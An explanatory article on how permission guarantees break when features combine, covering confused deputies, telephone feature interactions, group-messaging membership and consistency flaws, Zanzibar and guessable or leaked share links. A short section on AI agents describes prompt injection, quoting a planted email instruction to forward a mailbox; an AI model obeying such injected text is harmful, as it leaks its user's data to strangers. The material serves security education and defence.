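# How permission guarantees fail when features combine, and what this means for AI agent sandboxes

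## What does a permission promise, and what is a feature interaction?

A permission system is the part of a computer system that controls which people and programs may read, change or send which data. Examples include the file permissions on a shared computer, the member list of a group chat, the "anyone with the link" setting on a document and the token that lets a calendar app read someone's email. Each comes with a permission guarantee, which is a promise about who can do what to which data under stated assumptions. Engineers usually check these guarantees one feature at a time, but the guarantees can still fail because two features that each work as intended may together allow something that neither allows alone. Operating-system designers ran into this problem in the 1970s and telephone engineers in the late 1980s. It matters again for AI agents, which combine tools while they run, in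 sequences that no designer chose.

### The access table

The usual way to write permissions down comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. The description has subjects (Lampson's own word is "domains"), which are the people or running programs that act; objects, which are the things that need protection; and rights, such as "read" and "write". A table has one row for each subject and one column for each object, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A small office might have this one:

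| | Payroll file | Notice file |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, write | read, write |
| Bob | read | read, write |
| Carol | none | read |

Carol's "none" means only that her own request to open the payroll file will fail, so she may still learn what is in it. If Bob copies a salary into the notice file, Carol can read it there, and the table allows all three operations: Bob's read, Bob's write and Carol's read. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder treat control over information after its release as a separate level of protection, which they call "putting strings on information". They found that few systems attempted it and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

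The table also changes, and a guarantee has to hold as it changes. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering that requires checking O'Hara's cell, then whether O'Hara may change that cell, then whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on.

Delegation, giving another person or program some of one's authority, is a change of this sort. Lampson's model regulates it with a "copy flag", a mark on an individual right. If Alice's right to read the payroll file carries the flag, she can copy the right into Carol's cell and choose whether Carol's copy carries the flag too. Without the flag, Carol can still read the file and share what she reads, but she cannot give anyone else the right to read it.

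### Lists, capabilities and bearer tokens

Most cells in a large table are empty, so real systems store it in pieces. Storing it by column gives each object an access control list, which records who may use the object and how. The payroll file's list would hold "Alice: read, write" and "Bob: read". Storing it by row gives each subject a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it. Bob would hold two capabilities.

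Saltzer and Schroeder compare access control to a guard at a door. With a list, the guard looks up the visitor's name. With a capability, the visitor presents a ticket, and the guard need not know who the visitor is or how they got the ticket. Tickets are quick to check, but they make it harder to tell who is accountable for an access. Most real systems, they say, use both. The level that people see uses a list, and its guard issues temporary tickets for the underlying machinery to use.

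Textbooks often present access control lists and capabilities as two ways of dividing the same table of permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that this holds only while the table doesn't change, and that it hides a difference in how programs request access. In a list system, a program supplies a file's name, which carries no authority, and the system separately checks whether the program has the right to use the file. In the capability systems they defend, a program cannot designate an object without also presenting the authority to use it. They use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is Unix file permissions, where a program's request to open a file succeeds or fails without the program ever indicating which of its rights it is relying on.

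A bearer token is a digital credential that works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how web services use them. The owner of some data approves an app's request, an authorization server issues the app a token, and the app presents the token whenever it asks for the data. The app does not have to prove that the server issued the token to it. In this respect a bearer token resembles a capability, but it is looser in two ways. First, the token represents a scope and a duration, while the request names the item the app wants, so naming and authority are again separate. Second, anyone who obtains a copy of the token can use it, whereas in the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to reach.

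Whichever form the permissions take, a component called the reference monitor has to check every access. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* traces the idea to the Anderson Report, a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and gives its three requirements: the monitor must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. A monitor enforces whatever rules its owners give it. Irvine calls it the only effective tool of its kind, but accepts that it doesn't solve some problems, including inference and aggregation, where someone works out a protected fact from answers they were allowed to have. A perfect monitor for the office table would also allow Bob's copy.

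### The confused deputy

Ambient authority becomes dangerous when a program acts with authority from more than one source, as programs often do. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a "nearly true" account of how this went wrong about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, and the compiler wrote these to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file named BILL. A user learned this name and gave it as the destination for debugging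 output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. It had permission to write in SYSX but used that permission for the wrong purpose.

Hardy asks who is to blame and rejects the obvious repairs to the compiler. Refusing file names in other directories would block users who had sound reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing names in SYSX might block people with legitimate access to files there, and that directory name did not exist when the programmer wrote the code. Refusing BILL in particular would mean that somebody had to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concludes that the debugging code was correct when written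 and became wrong when the staff added the licence.

Tymshare first tried to fix this by adding a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it meant to use. But some applications soon needed more than two, and authority covered more than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over. Miller and colleagues agree that this rules out the common case, in which a malicious party names something it may not access, but they add that no security model stops people from writing bad programs. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each one until one works can still become a confused deputy.

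### Feature interaction

Telephone engineers met the same pattern on a larger scale. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, written at AT&T, defines a feature as "an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose", and a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining what the whole system does. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, define interactions similarly and explain that they surprise people because different developers usually add features at different times and test them in isolation. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, give a definition that can be used as a test, in which features f and g interact if f behaves differently when g is present than when g is absent. By that definition, Hardy's debugging option (f) interacts with the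 licence (g).

The standard telephone example combines call screening, which stops a line from calling certain numbers, with call forwarding, which sends a line's incoming calls to another number. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, describes a parent who blocks a number on the home line. The child sets the home line to forward to that number and then, from home, calls home. Suppose the switch runs screening first:

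1. Screening compares the number that the child dialled, the home number, with the blocked list. It is not there, so the call proceeds.
2. Forwarding replaces the home number with the blocked number.
3. The switch connects the call.

Running forwarding first fixes this case, because screening then checks the blocked number and stops the call, but it can also stop calls the owner wants. In Bredereke's second example, the owner of a home line has blocked all long-distance calls and later forwards the line to a friend's house in a neighbouring town while staying there. When somebody calls the home number, forwarding replaces it with the friend's long-distance number, which screening blocks, so the owner misses every call.

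| Order of features | Child forwards home line to blocked number and calls home | Owner bars long-distance calls and forwards to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, then forwarding | Call connects; the parent's block fails | Call connects, as the owner wants |
| Forwarding, then screening | Call stops, as the parent wants | Call stops; the forwarding fails |

Neither order serves both households. Bredereke argues that forwarding changes what it means to be the "called" party. Before forwarding existed, the number someone dialled and the line that rang were the same, and screening relied on this unwritten assumption. Bredereke proposes defining screening on top of forwarding, so that screening uses the extended meaning of "called". One rule that would satisfy both households is to compare the blocked list with the final destination only for calls placed from the home phone. Applying this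 rule requires information from both features, because where the call began matters to screening and forwarding decides where it will end.

Better information does not always resolve a feature interaction, because the people using the features may want incompatible things. In an example from Calder and colleagues, subscriber A blocks outgoing calls to C, while subscriber B forwards calls to C when busy. If A calls B while B is busy, either A's block or B's forwarding must fail, and somebody has to decide which takes priority.

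Several of Zave's other examples are failures of privacy or blocking. In one, Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his address, and has also turned on an automatic holiday reply. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real address. The automatic reply then goes directly from that address to Alice, which reveals it to her. In another, Carol blocks calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose line forwards the call to Carol and relabels it as coming from Bob, so Carol's phone rings.

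Zave insists that some interactions are wanted, and complains that most of the literature assumes the opposite. For example, a doctor can have a personal number used only for medical work. When the doctor calls patients from home, an identification feature shows them this number instead of the home number. If a patient calls it back later, a second feature routes the call to wherever the doctor is. Together, the two features keep the home number private and still let the patient reach the doctor. Sometimes the same behaviour is right in one setting and wrong in another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should follow him there. But if Alice has borrowed Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is Bob's secretary, Alice's calls should not go on to Carol.

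So a rule against all interactions would be useless. Au and Atlee divide the work into two tasks, confirming the interactions that the designers specified and detecting the ones they did not. The second task is hard. Bredereke puts the number of features in telephone switching systems in the hundreds, and 200 features already make 19,900 pairs, not counting groups of three or the order in which features run. Au and Atlee's automated method detected 11 of the 23 known interactions in a published benchmark.

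### Agents and their tools

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox, run a program or fetch a web page. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and it lets a user combine tools that their authors never tested together. Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction, such as "Forward the rest of the mailbox" in an incoming email.

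An agent that reads a stranger's email with its user's authority is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because one party supplies the authority and another names the target. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a software security vendor, draws this comparison, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates", and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

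### Faulty checks, and correct checks that fail together

A permission guarantee can break because one check is faulty. If a screening feature ignored the last digit of each number on its list, it would let blocked calls through, and a test of screening alone could find the mistake. In the telephone example screening has no such mistake. It compares the dialled number with the list and gets the right result, forwarding does what its subscriber asked, and the blocked call connects. One of the formal approaches that Calder and colleagues review defines interaction in just this way: each feature satisfies its own properties when it runs alone, but the combined system does not satisfy all of them at once. (Why parts that are each secure can form an insecure whole has a theory of its own.)

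A check is faulty relative to a specification, and the specification of screening was adequate as long as every call ended at the number the caller dialled. Screening was therefore not faulty all along for failing to check the final destination, and the distinction is more than hindsight. Similarly, Hardy's programmer could not have guarded against a directory that had no name yet. The two kinds of failure also need different repairs. An engineer can fix the missing digit without asking anyone what the feature is for, but fixing the screening failure requires someone to decide first whether the parent meant to block a number on the keypad or a person at the far end of the line.

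## Who can read a group's messages and files as members, devices and content change?

Only the members of a group chat are supposed to be able to read its messages. End-to-end encryption, in which only the participants' devices hold the keys that unlock a message, protects the messages from anyone who intercepts the traffic, but it doesn't control who the members are. An app encrypts each message for whoever is on the member list at that moment, so anyone who can edit the list can add themselves and read new messages without breaking the encryption. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara applies here too, because who can read the messages depends on who can change the member list as well as who is on it now.

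### How sender keys work

An app could encrypt every group message separately for each recipient, but in a group of 1,000 people that means about 1,000 encryptions and uploads for one line of text. WhatsApp and Signal instead use a protocol called Sender Keys, which Balbás, Collins and Gajland (2023), in *Analysis and Improvements of the Sender Keys Protocol for Group Messaging*, set out formally. Every sending device has its own sender key, which consists of a secret "chain key" and a public key for checking the sender's signature. Suppose Alice's phone sends its first message to a group with Bob and Carol:

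1. The phone generates a random chain key, ck₁, and a pair of signing keys.
2. It sends ck₁ and the public signing key to Bob's and Carol's devices, over the encrypted one-to-one channel that it already has with each.
3. It computes a message key, mk₁ = H₁(ck₁), and encrypts the message with it.
4. It replaces the chain key with ck₂ = H₂(ck₁).
5. It signs the encrypted message and uploads one copy, which the server passes on to the whole group.
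6. Bob's and Carol's devices check the signature, compute mk₁ from their own copies of ck₁, decrypt the message and move on to ck₂.

H₁ and H₂ are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A device that holds ck₅ can therefore compute ck₆ and every later chain key, but not ck₄.

This makes adding a member easier than removing one. When Dave joins, Alice's phone sends him its current chain key, which lets him decrypt her later messages but not her earlier ones. When Carol leaves, she can still derive all of Alice's later keys from the chain key she holds, so Alice's phone has to generate a new sender key and send it to everyone who remains. Every other remaining member's device has to do the same. In WhatsApp, each device records the change and waits until its next message to send out its new key.

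### Who writes the member list

In *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp*, presented at the Eurocrypt cryptography conference in 2025, Albrecht, Dowling and Jones proved what WhatsApp's version of this protocol guarantees. WhatsApp does not publish its source code, so they reconstructed the protocol from the company's white paper and its web client's code as of May 2023. WhatsApp's engineers confirmed that the description was correct.

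They proved that a message stays confidential between the device that sends it and the verified devices of the group's members, and that a device accepts messages only from such devices. Both properties still hold when the group's membership or a member's devices change. The proof is by reduction, meaning that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of the encryption or signature schemes it uses, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

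The theorem takes the member list as given, and WhatsApp's server supplies that list. A request to add someone travels to the server over a protected connection, but the other members' apps cannot verify who sent it. According to King's College London's *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a decade ago* (2025), the server designates the new person as a member and then informs the group, and the cryptography does not ensure that only existing members can make such changes. Anyone who controls the server can therefore add a person no member invited. The next time Alice sends a message, her phone follows the protocol and sends the intruder her chain key.

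Researchers first reported the membership problem in 2017. Albrecht and colleagues call it a critical vulnerability and ask readers to treat the guarantees in their theorem as conditional on WhatsApp fixing it. According to King's College London, Telegram and Matrix share the weakness, but Signal does not.

WhatsApp replied that members of every group receive a notice when someone new joins, and that users can also turn on notices of changes to a contact's "security code", a number computed from that contact's keys. Because of the join notices, an intruder cannot be invisible, since a correctly working app shows everyone it sends keys to. But no member has to approve the newcomer, and if a member overlooks the notice, their app keeps sending keys to the intruder. WhatsApp groups can have 1,024 members, and Albrecht and colleagues point out that an intruder using the name "Alice" in a group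 of that size is fairly well hidden.

The server also sends the member list to each device separately and can send them different lists. If Alice checks the members on her phone, she learns nothing about the list on her laptop, and Bob cannot check on her behalf.

Security-code notices, which are off by default, would alert users who had turned them on that the server had swapped an existing contact's keys. They don't help against an added stranger, because the stranger's code is new to the group and has not changed. WhatsApp also keeps a log that lets outside auditors check which keys belong to which user. Albrecht and colleagues left this log out of their analysis, and it covers users' keys, not group membership.

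So the notices give attentive members a chance to detect an intruder, but they don't stop the server from adding one. The danger is limited because exploiting this requires control of WhatsApp's servers, which an ordinary outsider doesn't have. However, the server's operator is also the party that end-to-end encryption is meant to keep out.

### Linked devices, shared history and removal

People join groups, but devices read messages, and each WhatsApp user has a phone and may link "companion" devices such as a laptop. The set of readers can change in several ways, and different parties control them:

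| Change | Who authorizes it | Effect on who can read |
|---|---|---|
| A member links a laptop | The member's phone, by signature | The laptop gets new messages, and the phone can send it old ones |
| A member unlinks a laptop | The member's phone, by signature | The laptop loses new messages once other members' apps learn of the change |
| A person joins the group | The server, normally at a member's request | The newcomer gets new messages |
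| A member sends chat history to a newcomer | That member, if the admins allow it | The newcomer gets up to 100 old messages |
| A person leaves the group | The server, normally at a member's request | The person loses new messages once other members' apps learn of the change |

Linking a laptop lets it read messages in every group its owner belongs to, without the other members' approval. The phone signs a list of its owner's devices, and the phone and laptop each sign a statement about the other, so neither can create the link alone. The server passes these lists on but cannot add devices to them.

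A hostile server can withhold an updated device list, which matters when someone has just unlinked a stolen laptop. WhatsApp limits the damage in two ways. One-to-one messages, including the ones that carry sender keys, contain the timestamp of the sender's latest device list, so the recipient's app can tell that it has missed an update. Device lists also expire after 35 days, and if no valid list arrives, other people's apps send only to the phone. The server can therefore delay a laptop's removal by 35 days at most. The group's member list has no signature or expiry date, and the server can add a stranger to it at any time.

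History sharing changes who can read messages after they are sent. A newly linked laptop receives only current chain keys, so it cannot decrypt the group's earlier messages. But the phone can encrypt its own copy of the conversation and send it to the laptop, which can then display the earlier messages. This is a feature interaction like the telephone examples, and a wanted one, since most people who link a laptop expect to find their chats on it.

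In the version of WhatsApp that Albrecht and colleagues studied, a phone shared message history only with the same person's other devices. In February 2026, WhatsApp's *Introducing Group Message History* (2026) announced that group members could send between 25 and 100 recent messages to someone new. The whole group is notified. Admins can switch the option off for ordinary members, though not for themselves, and in October the company said it was testing ways to share history with fewer clicks. WhatsApp presents the feature as a replacement for screenshots and forwarded messages, and any member could already have shown a newcomer anything, as Bob could with the payroll file. Still, the sender-key design gave people who wrote in a small group some reason to expect that later arrivals would not see earlier messages, and a single member can now use the feature to show them recent ones. The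 2025 proof does not cover this feature.

Removing someone from a group takes effect one sender at a time. The theorem protects messages Alice's phone sends after the server notifies it of Carol's removal, so a hostile server could let Carol keep reading Alice's messages by withholding that notice. Carol also keeps whatever she has already received. Albrecht and colleagues found no sign that apps delete the keys for checking a removed member's messages, so Carol might still be able to post. However, their inspection was not exhaustive, and another check may prevent this.

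Someone who has copied a device's keys can read the group's messages without appearing on any member or device list. In principle the thief loses access over time, because the one-to-one channels between devices keep refreshing their keys, and new sender keys travel over those channels. Earlier analyses assumed one channel between any two devices, but WhatsApp keeps up to 40 per pair, and a thief who holds a device's long-term identity key can open another at any time. Replacing the sender keys then does not reliably shut the thief out, because the new keys may travel over a channel the thief controls. Unlinking the device works better. If the stolen keys belong to a laptop, its owner can remove it from the signed device list, and other people's apps will stop sending to it. If they belong to the phone, the owner has to start again with a new identity.

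### When members see different conversations

*Send and Pretend* (Gegenhuber, Grefner and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether everyone in a group sees the same conversation, called transcript consistency, assuming the server is honest but a member is not. The researchers tested WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema with modified apps, using only their own accounts, and found that none provides it in any form. A member can send different versions of a message to different people, or leave some people out, and neither the server nor the recipients get a warning. In one demonstration, Alice sees the correct details of a meeting, Bob sees another time and place, and Carol sees nothing.

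In iMessage and Threema, a sender can send different messages to different members of a group, because both apps encrypt each group message separately for every recipient and nothing forces the copies to match. With sender keys, the server distributes one encrypted message to everybody, but a sender can still get around this through a feature meant for reliability. When a device cannot decrypt a group message, for example after a reset, it asks for the message again. The sender's app replies over the one-to-one channel, and the second copy need not match the first. A dishonest sender can also cause the failure on purpose by giving one recipient a different key. WhatsApp's apps even accepted resent messages that they had never requested, and Signal's still accepted group messages over the one-to-one channel, which Signal had used for groups before 2021. Broadcasting and resending each work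 as intended, but as long as apps accept messages resent this way, broadcasting cannot ensure that everyone reads the same thing.

This breaks consistency but not secrecy, because no outsider reads anything and the dishonest member was entitled to read and write in the chat. It is debatable whether the companies ever promised consistency. Signal told the researchers that transcript consistency is not currently one of its explicit security goals.

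Polls made the matter more serious. Threema has had them since 2015, and WhatsApp added them in 2022, iMessage and Signal in 2025. When two people remember a message differently they can compare phones, but a poll produces a total that the app presents as the group's decision. In Signal and Threema, a vote refers to an option by its position in the list. In the researchers' example, Mallory creates a poll on whether to attack or retreat and sends Bob the options in reverse order:

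| | First option | Second option | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's phone | Attack | Retreat | Second (retreat) |
| Bob's phone | Retreat | Attack | First (retreat) |

Alice and Bob both want to retreat. Bob votes for the first option, which means retreat on his phone but attack on Alice's and Mallory's. Their votes therefore tie on those two phones, and Mallory's vote decides the result. Swapping the order of the options does not work on WhatsApp, because each vote there refers to a hash of the chosen option, a short code computed from its text. But the hash leaves out the question, so Mallory could send some members the opposite question with the same answers.

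Gegenhuber and colleagues distinguish four strengths of consistency. In the weakest, all members eventually have the same set of messages, in whatever order. A stronger version also fixes the order of each person's own messages. A third has members agree on the same messages and on a partial order among them, which may leave some pairs unordered, and the strongest gives everyone a single order for the whole conversation. Their proposed repair aims for the weakest, with small changes to the Sender Keys protocol:

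- Apps reject resent messages that they did not request.
- Apps accept group messages only as broadcasts to the whole group, and use one-to-one channels only to distribute sender keys.
- When a device asks for a message again, the whole group learns of the request.
- Any change of membership starts a new group, and the server puts a timestamp on every message.

If every message decrypts, all members have the same messages. If one fails to decrypt, the app warns that its content may differ between members and shows how often each participant has been involved in such failures. Rebroadcasting the failed message to everyone so that each app could compare copies was considered but rejected, because the rebroadcast can also fail to decrypt and there is no clear point at which to stop.

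The repair assumes that the server delivers messages faithfully. The researchers consider this a small additional assumption because a server can already drop any message. Their short trial produced no decryption failures in normal use, but how often honest users would see false alarms is unknown, and measuring the rate properly would need the companies' help. Signal's server deliberately does not keep a readable list of group members, so it cannot check that a broadcast went to all of them. The members' apps would have to do this instead. The repair does not help iMessage or Threema, which have no broadcast to enforce.

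The companies have mostly declined to change their protocols. Meta paid a $1,000 bounty and plans to protect the poll question with a hash. Threema plans to stop one voter from inflating the count, and Apple has no plans in this area. Signal said its current redesign of group chats might bring transcript consistency closer to its future goals. Leaving the protocols mostly unchanged may be reasonable for groups of friends, but it is harder to defend for groups of hundreds whose members joined through a link, or for officials who make decisions in a chat.

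### Shared files and the "new enemy"

A file service checks an access control list every time someone opens a document, rather than handing out keys as an encrypted chat does. On a single computer, removing a person from the list would take effect at once, but large services keep copies of their lists in many places, and the copies do not all change at the same moment.

Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, a 2019 paper, describe the system that stores and checks permissions for Google services including Drive, Calendar, Photos and YouTube. At the time it held more than two trillion lists, copied to tens of data centres, and performed millions of checks per second. One list can refer to another, so a document can inherit its readers from the folder that contains it. The engineers wanted above all to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has just lost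 access can read material that arrives afterwards. With invented times, their first example runs like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Alice removes Bob from the folder's list |
| 10:01 | Alice asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder |
| 10:02 | Charlie moves them, and they inherit the folder's list |
| 10:03 | Bob tries to open one of them |

If the check at 10:03 reflects the 10:02 change but not the 10:00 one, Bob gets access. Both changes were legitimate and both eventually reach every data centre, but the check fails because they are applied out of order. In the second example, Alice removes Bob from an existing document's list, Charlie adds text to the document, and Bob reads the new text because the check uses a copy of the list from before his removal. A list that is a few seconds old does little harm while the document stays the same, since Bob could have read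 the same text a few seconds earlier, but it does harm when combined with new content.

Zanzibar cannot always detect that one event led to another, because Alice may ask Charlie by telephone. Its first safeguard is therefore Spanner, a database that gives the earlier of two changes the lower timestamp if it could have led to the later one. Each check uses a snapshot, which includes every change up to some time T and none after it. This solves the folder example. In a snapshot from before 10:02, the new documents do not yet inherit the folder's list, so Bob has no access through it. Any snapshot from 10:02 or later also includes his removal at 10:00, so the list gives him no access then either.

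The second example needs something more, because the text of a document lives in the application's own storage, outside Zanzibar. The paper's answer is a consistency token, which Google calls a "zookie":

1. When Charlie is about to save the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may. Zanzibar answers this kind of request from the latest snapshot and returns a token that contains the snapshot's timestamp.
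2. The application stores the token together with the new text, in a single operation.
3. When Bob later tries to read that version, the application sends the token along with its request. Zanzibar may use any snapshot that is at least as recent as the token.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so the token's timestamp is later than his removal. Every snapshot that Zanzibar may use therefore includes the removal. Using the latest snapshot for every check would also have worked, but would have required slow communication between continents. The token sets only the earliest snapshot allowed, so Zanzibar can answer most checks from a nearby copy. More than 95 per cent of checks took under 10 milliseconds.

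WhatsApp's sender keys have no equivalent of this token. The sender's device sends each message to the members on its own list, and nothing attached to the message requires that list to be sufficiently recent.

Zanzibar's guarantee is narrower than "Bob loses access at 10:00". Bob may still be able to open the old version of a document for a short while, because that version's token predates his removal and allows Zanzibar to check access against an older snapshot. The guarantee also depends on each application requesting a token from Zanzibar whenever content changes, storing it with the right version and sending it back with later checks. An application that skipped one of these steps could still receive a correct answer about who had access at some earlier moment, and apply it to a document that has changed since.

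## Why does "anyone with the link" reach more people than intended?

Many file services offer an "anyone with the link" setting, which makes the server skip the access control list and open the document for any browser that requests the right web address. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, developer guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), calls such an address a capability URL because it both identifies the item and grants access to it. Password-reset links, Doodle polls and private calendar feeds work the same way.

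A shared link is therefore a capability written as text, and text is easy to copy. A link has no equivalent of Lampson's copy flag, so anyone who receives it can pass it on, and the server cannot distinguish invited readers from others. The link stays secret only if strangers cannot guess the address and no person or program that has it gives it away.

### How hard is a link to guess?

A link's token is the part that is supposed to be unpredictable. A six-character token made of digits and upper- and lower-case letters (62 choices per character) has 62⁶ ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁰ possible values, or about 36 bits. A 128-bit token has 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, about 6 × 10²⁷ times as many.

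Someone who scans for links usually doesn't need a particular one, so the share of tokens already in use matters as much as the total. If N of V possible tokens lead somewhere, a scanner needs about V/N random guesses for each hit. With 24 billion links in use, roughly the number of six-character links that one large service had in the mid-2010s, the figures are:

| Token | Possible values | Guesses per hit |
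|---|---|---|
| 6 characters | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 |
| 10 characters | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 35 million |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

At a billion guesses per second, it would take about 450 billion years to guess a valid 128-bit token. Tennison recommends at least 120 bits from a secure random number generator. The token must be random because even a long one is easy to guess if it just counts upwards.

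### Short links to private files

*Gone in Six Characters* (Georgiev and Shmatikov, 2016) studied what happened when cloud services offered short versions of long links. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, gave shared files long addresses that could include a capability key. Long addresses break across lines in emails and don't fit in text messages, so OneDrive also offered short links through the link-shortening service bit.ly.

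The researchers generated 100 million random six-character tokens and looked them up from 189 machines. About 42 million led to a web page. They repeated this with seven-character tokens, which were no harder to guess because nearly all of them began with "1", and 29 million led to a page. The six-character sample contained 2,130 working OneDrive links and the seven-character sample contained 22,069, each to a different account. For ethical reasons, the researchers recorded the files' names and types but did not open them.

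The long key and the shortener each worked as designed, but shortening gave the file a second address that was far easier to guess. Since either address opened the file, it was only as well protected as the short one.

An owner who shortened the link to one photo could also expose files and folders that had no short link. The long address behind each short link contained the account's identifier, and the key if there was one. Anyone with these details could open the account's top-level page on OneDrive, which listed everything else the owner had shared under that key or without a key. The researchers found 227,276 files this way from the 2,130 accounts in their first sample, and another 1.1 million from the second.

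About 7 per cent of the accounts had at least one folder that anyone could write to. OneDrive automatically copies new and changed files to the owner's devices, so a stranger could have used such a folder to put a malicious file on the owner's computer.

Google Maps used five-character tokens for its short links. Georgiev and Shmatikov tried about 7 per cent of the possible tokens and found 24 million working links, of which 2.4 million showed directions. More than 16,000 of these ran between a home and a hospital. The researchers could work out the name, age and address of one woman from the directions she had shared to a family-planning clinic.

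Google responded within a week of their report in September 2015 by giving new Maps links 11 or 12 characters. Microsoft had replied in August that sharing by short link "appears by design" and was not a security case. In March 2016 it removed the "shorten link" option, and around the same time a change to OneDrive closed the route from one file to the rest of the account. Microsoft said the researchers' analysis played no part in the decision to remove the option. Existing short OneDrive links still worked when the paper appeared, and scanners could still find them.

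Ten years later, guessable tokens remain common. For *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 33 million text messages from public SMS gateways, which are websites that display texts sent to disposable phone numbers. Links in these messages exposed personal data at 177 services, including lenders and insurers, and at 172 of them a visitor needed only the token in the link. At 125 services the token had fewer than 64 bits. The researchers altered tokens by hand, at most ten times per service, and reached other customers' data at 13 services. One vehicle transport company numbered its quotes in order. At 20 services, a link also let anyone who had it edit the customer's details or enter the account.

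### How a link travels

A long random token protects only against guessing. Browsers and websites were built on the premise that addresses are not secret, and Tennison lists many ordinary features that pass them on:

- When a page loads an image from another site, or a reader follows a link to one, the browser may send that site a "referrer" header containing the address of the page the reader was on.
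- Scripts from other companies can read the address of any page that includes them.
- Browsers keep a history of addresses, and some send it to a service that synchronizes it between devices. Some also send addresses to the browser's maker to check for fraudulent sites.
- Many address bars double as search boxes, so a link pasted with a stray space may go to a search engine as a query.

The referrer header tells site owners where their visitors come from, which is safe as long as the address itself grants no access. If the address is a capability URL, the header gives another site that access. Noah Mendelsohn raised a more general objection to a draft of the W3C guidance, in an email that Meijer (2014) quotes: "the Web is not in general designed to preserve such URL secrecy". In a post from the same year, which Durusau quotes on his blog, the W3C group behind the guidance described how private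 links from document-sharing services had leaked and exposed confidential files to third parties.

Messaging apps can also expose shared content through link previews, which show part of a page beside the link. OpenAI warns in *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* that a shared task's title may appear in a preview. Anyone who sees the message can then read the title without opening the link.

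People also forward links on purpose, and Tennison counts this among the reasons to use them. A person arranging a meeting between several organizations can send a link to one representative of each and trust them to pass it to the right colleagues. But if Alice sends Bob a link, the setting doesn't stop him from sharing it with others. She may never find out that it has spread, because only clues such as the visitor's network address distinguish a legitimate visit from any other, according to a 2014 draft of the W3C guidance.

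### Private chats in search results

A leaked link becomes much more serious once a search engine indexes it, because people can then find the page without having the link. Georgiev and Shmatikov report that between 2013 and 2015, Google indexed links that Uber customers had created to share their arrival times, which made many customers' addresses public. The same problem has since occurred with AI chatbots, involving more personal material.

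In July 2025, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* reported that a Google search returned nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some about addiction, abuse or mental illness. Many contained no identifying details. The true number of conversations was probably higher, and Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, later put it at almost 100,000.

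Users had opted in to letting their shared ChatGPT conversations appear in web searches. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the dialog, which had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear", according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025). On 31 July it announced that it was removing the option. OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted in *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* (Goodwin), that the option gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

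Whether a guarantee failed depends on what OpenAI had promised, and the promise changed. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compared archived copies of OpenAI's help page. In the copy from 26 April 2025, OpenAI said that search engines did not index shared links. In the copy from two days later, it said only that they did not do so by default, and that users could turn indexing on. If a chat's owner had ticked the box, ChatGPT did what the label described, so the later promise held and the owner had misunderstood it. The guarantee failed if any chat appeared in search results without the box ticked, but none of these reports identifies such a case.

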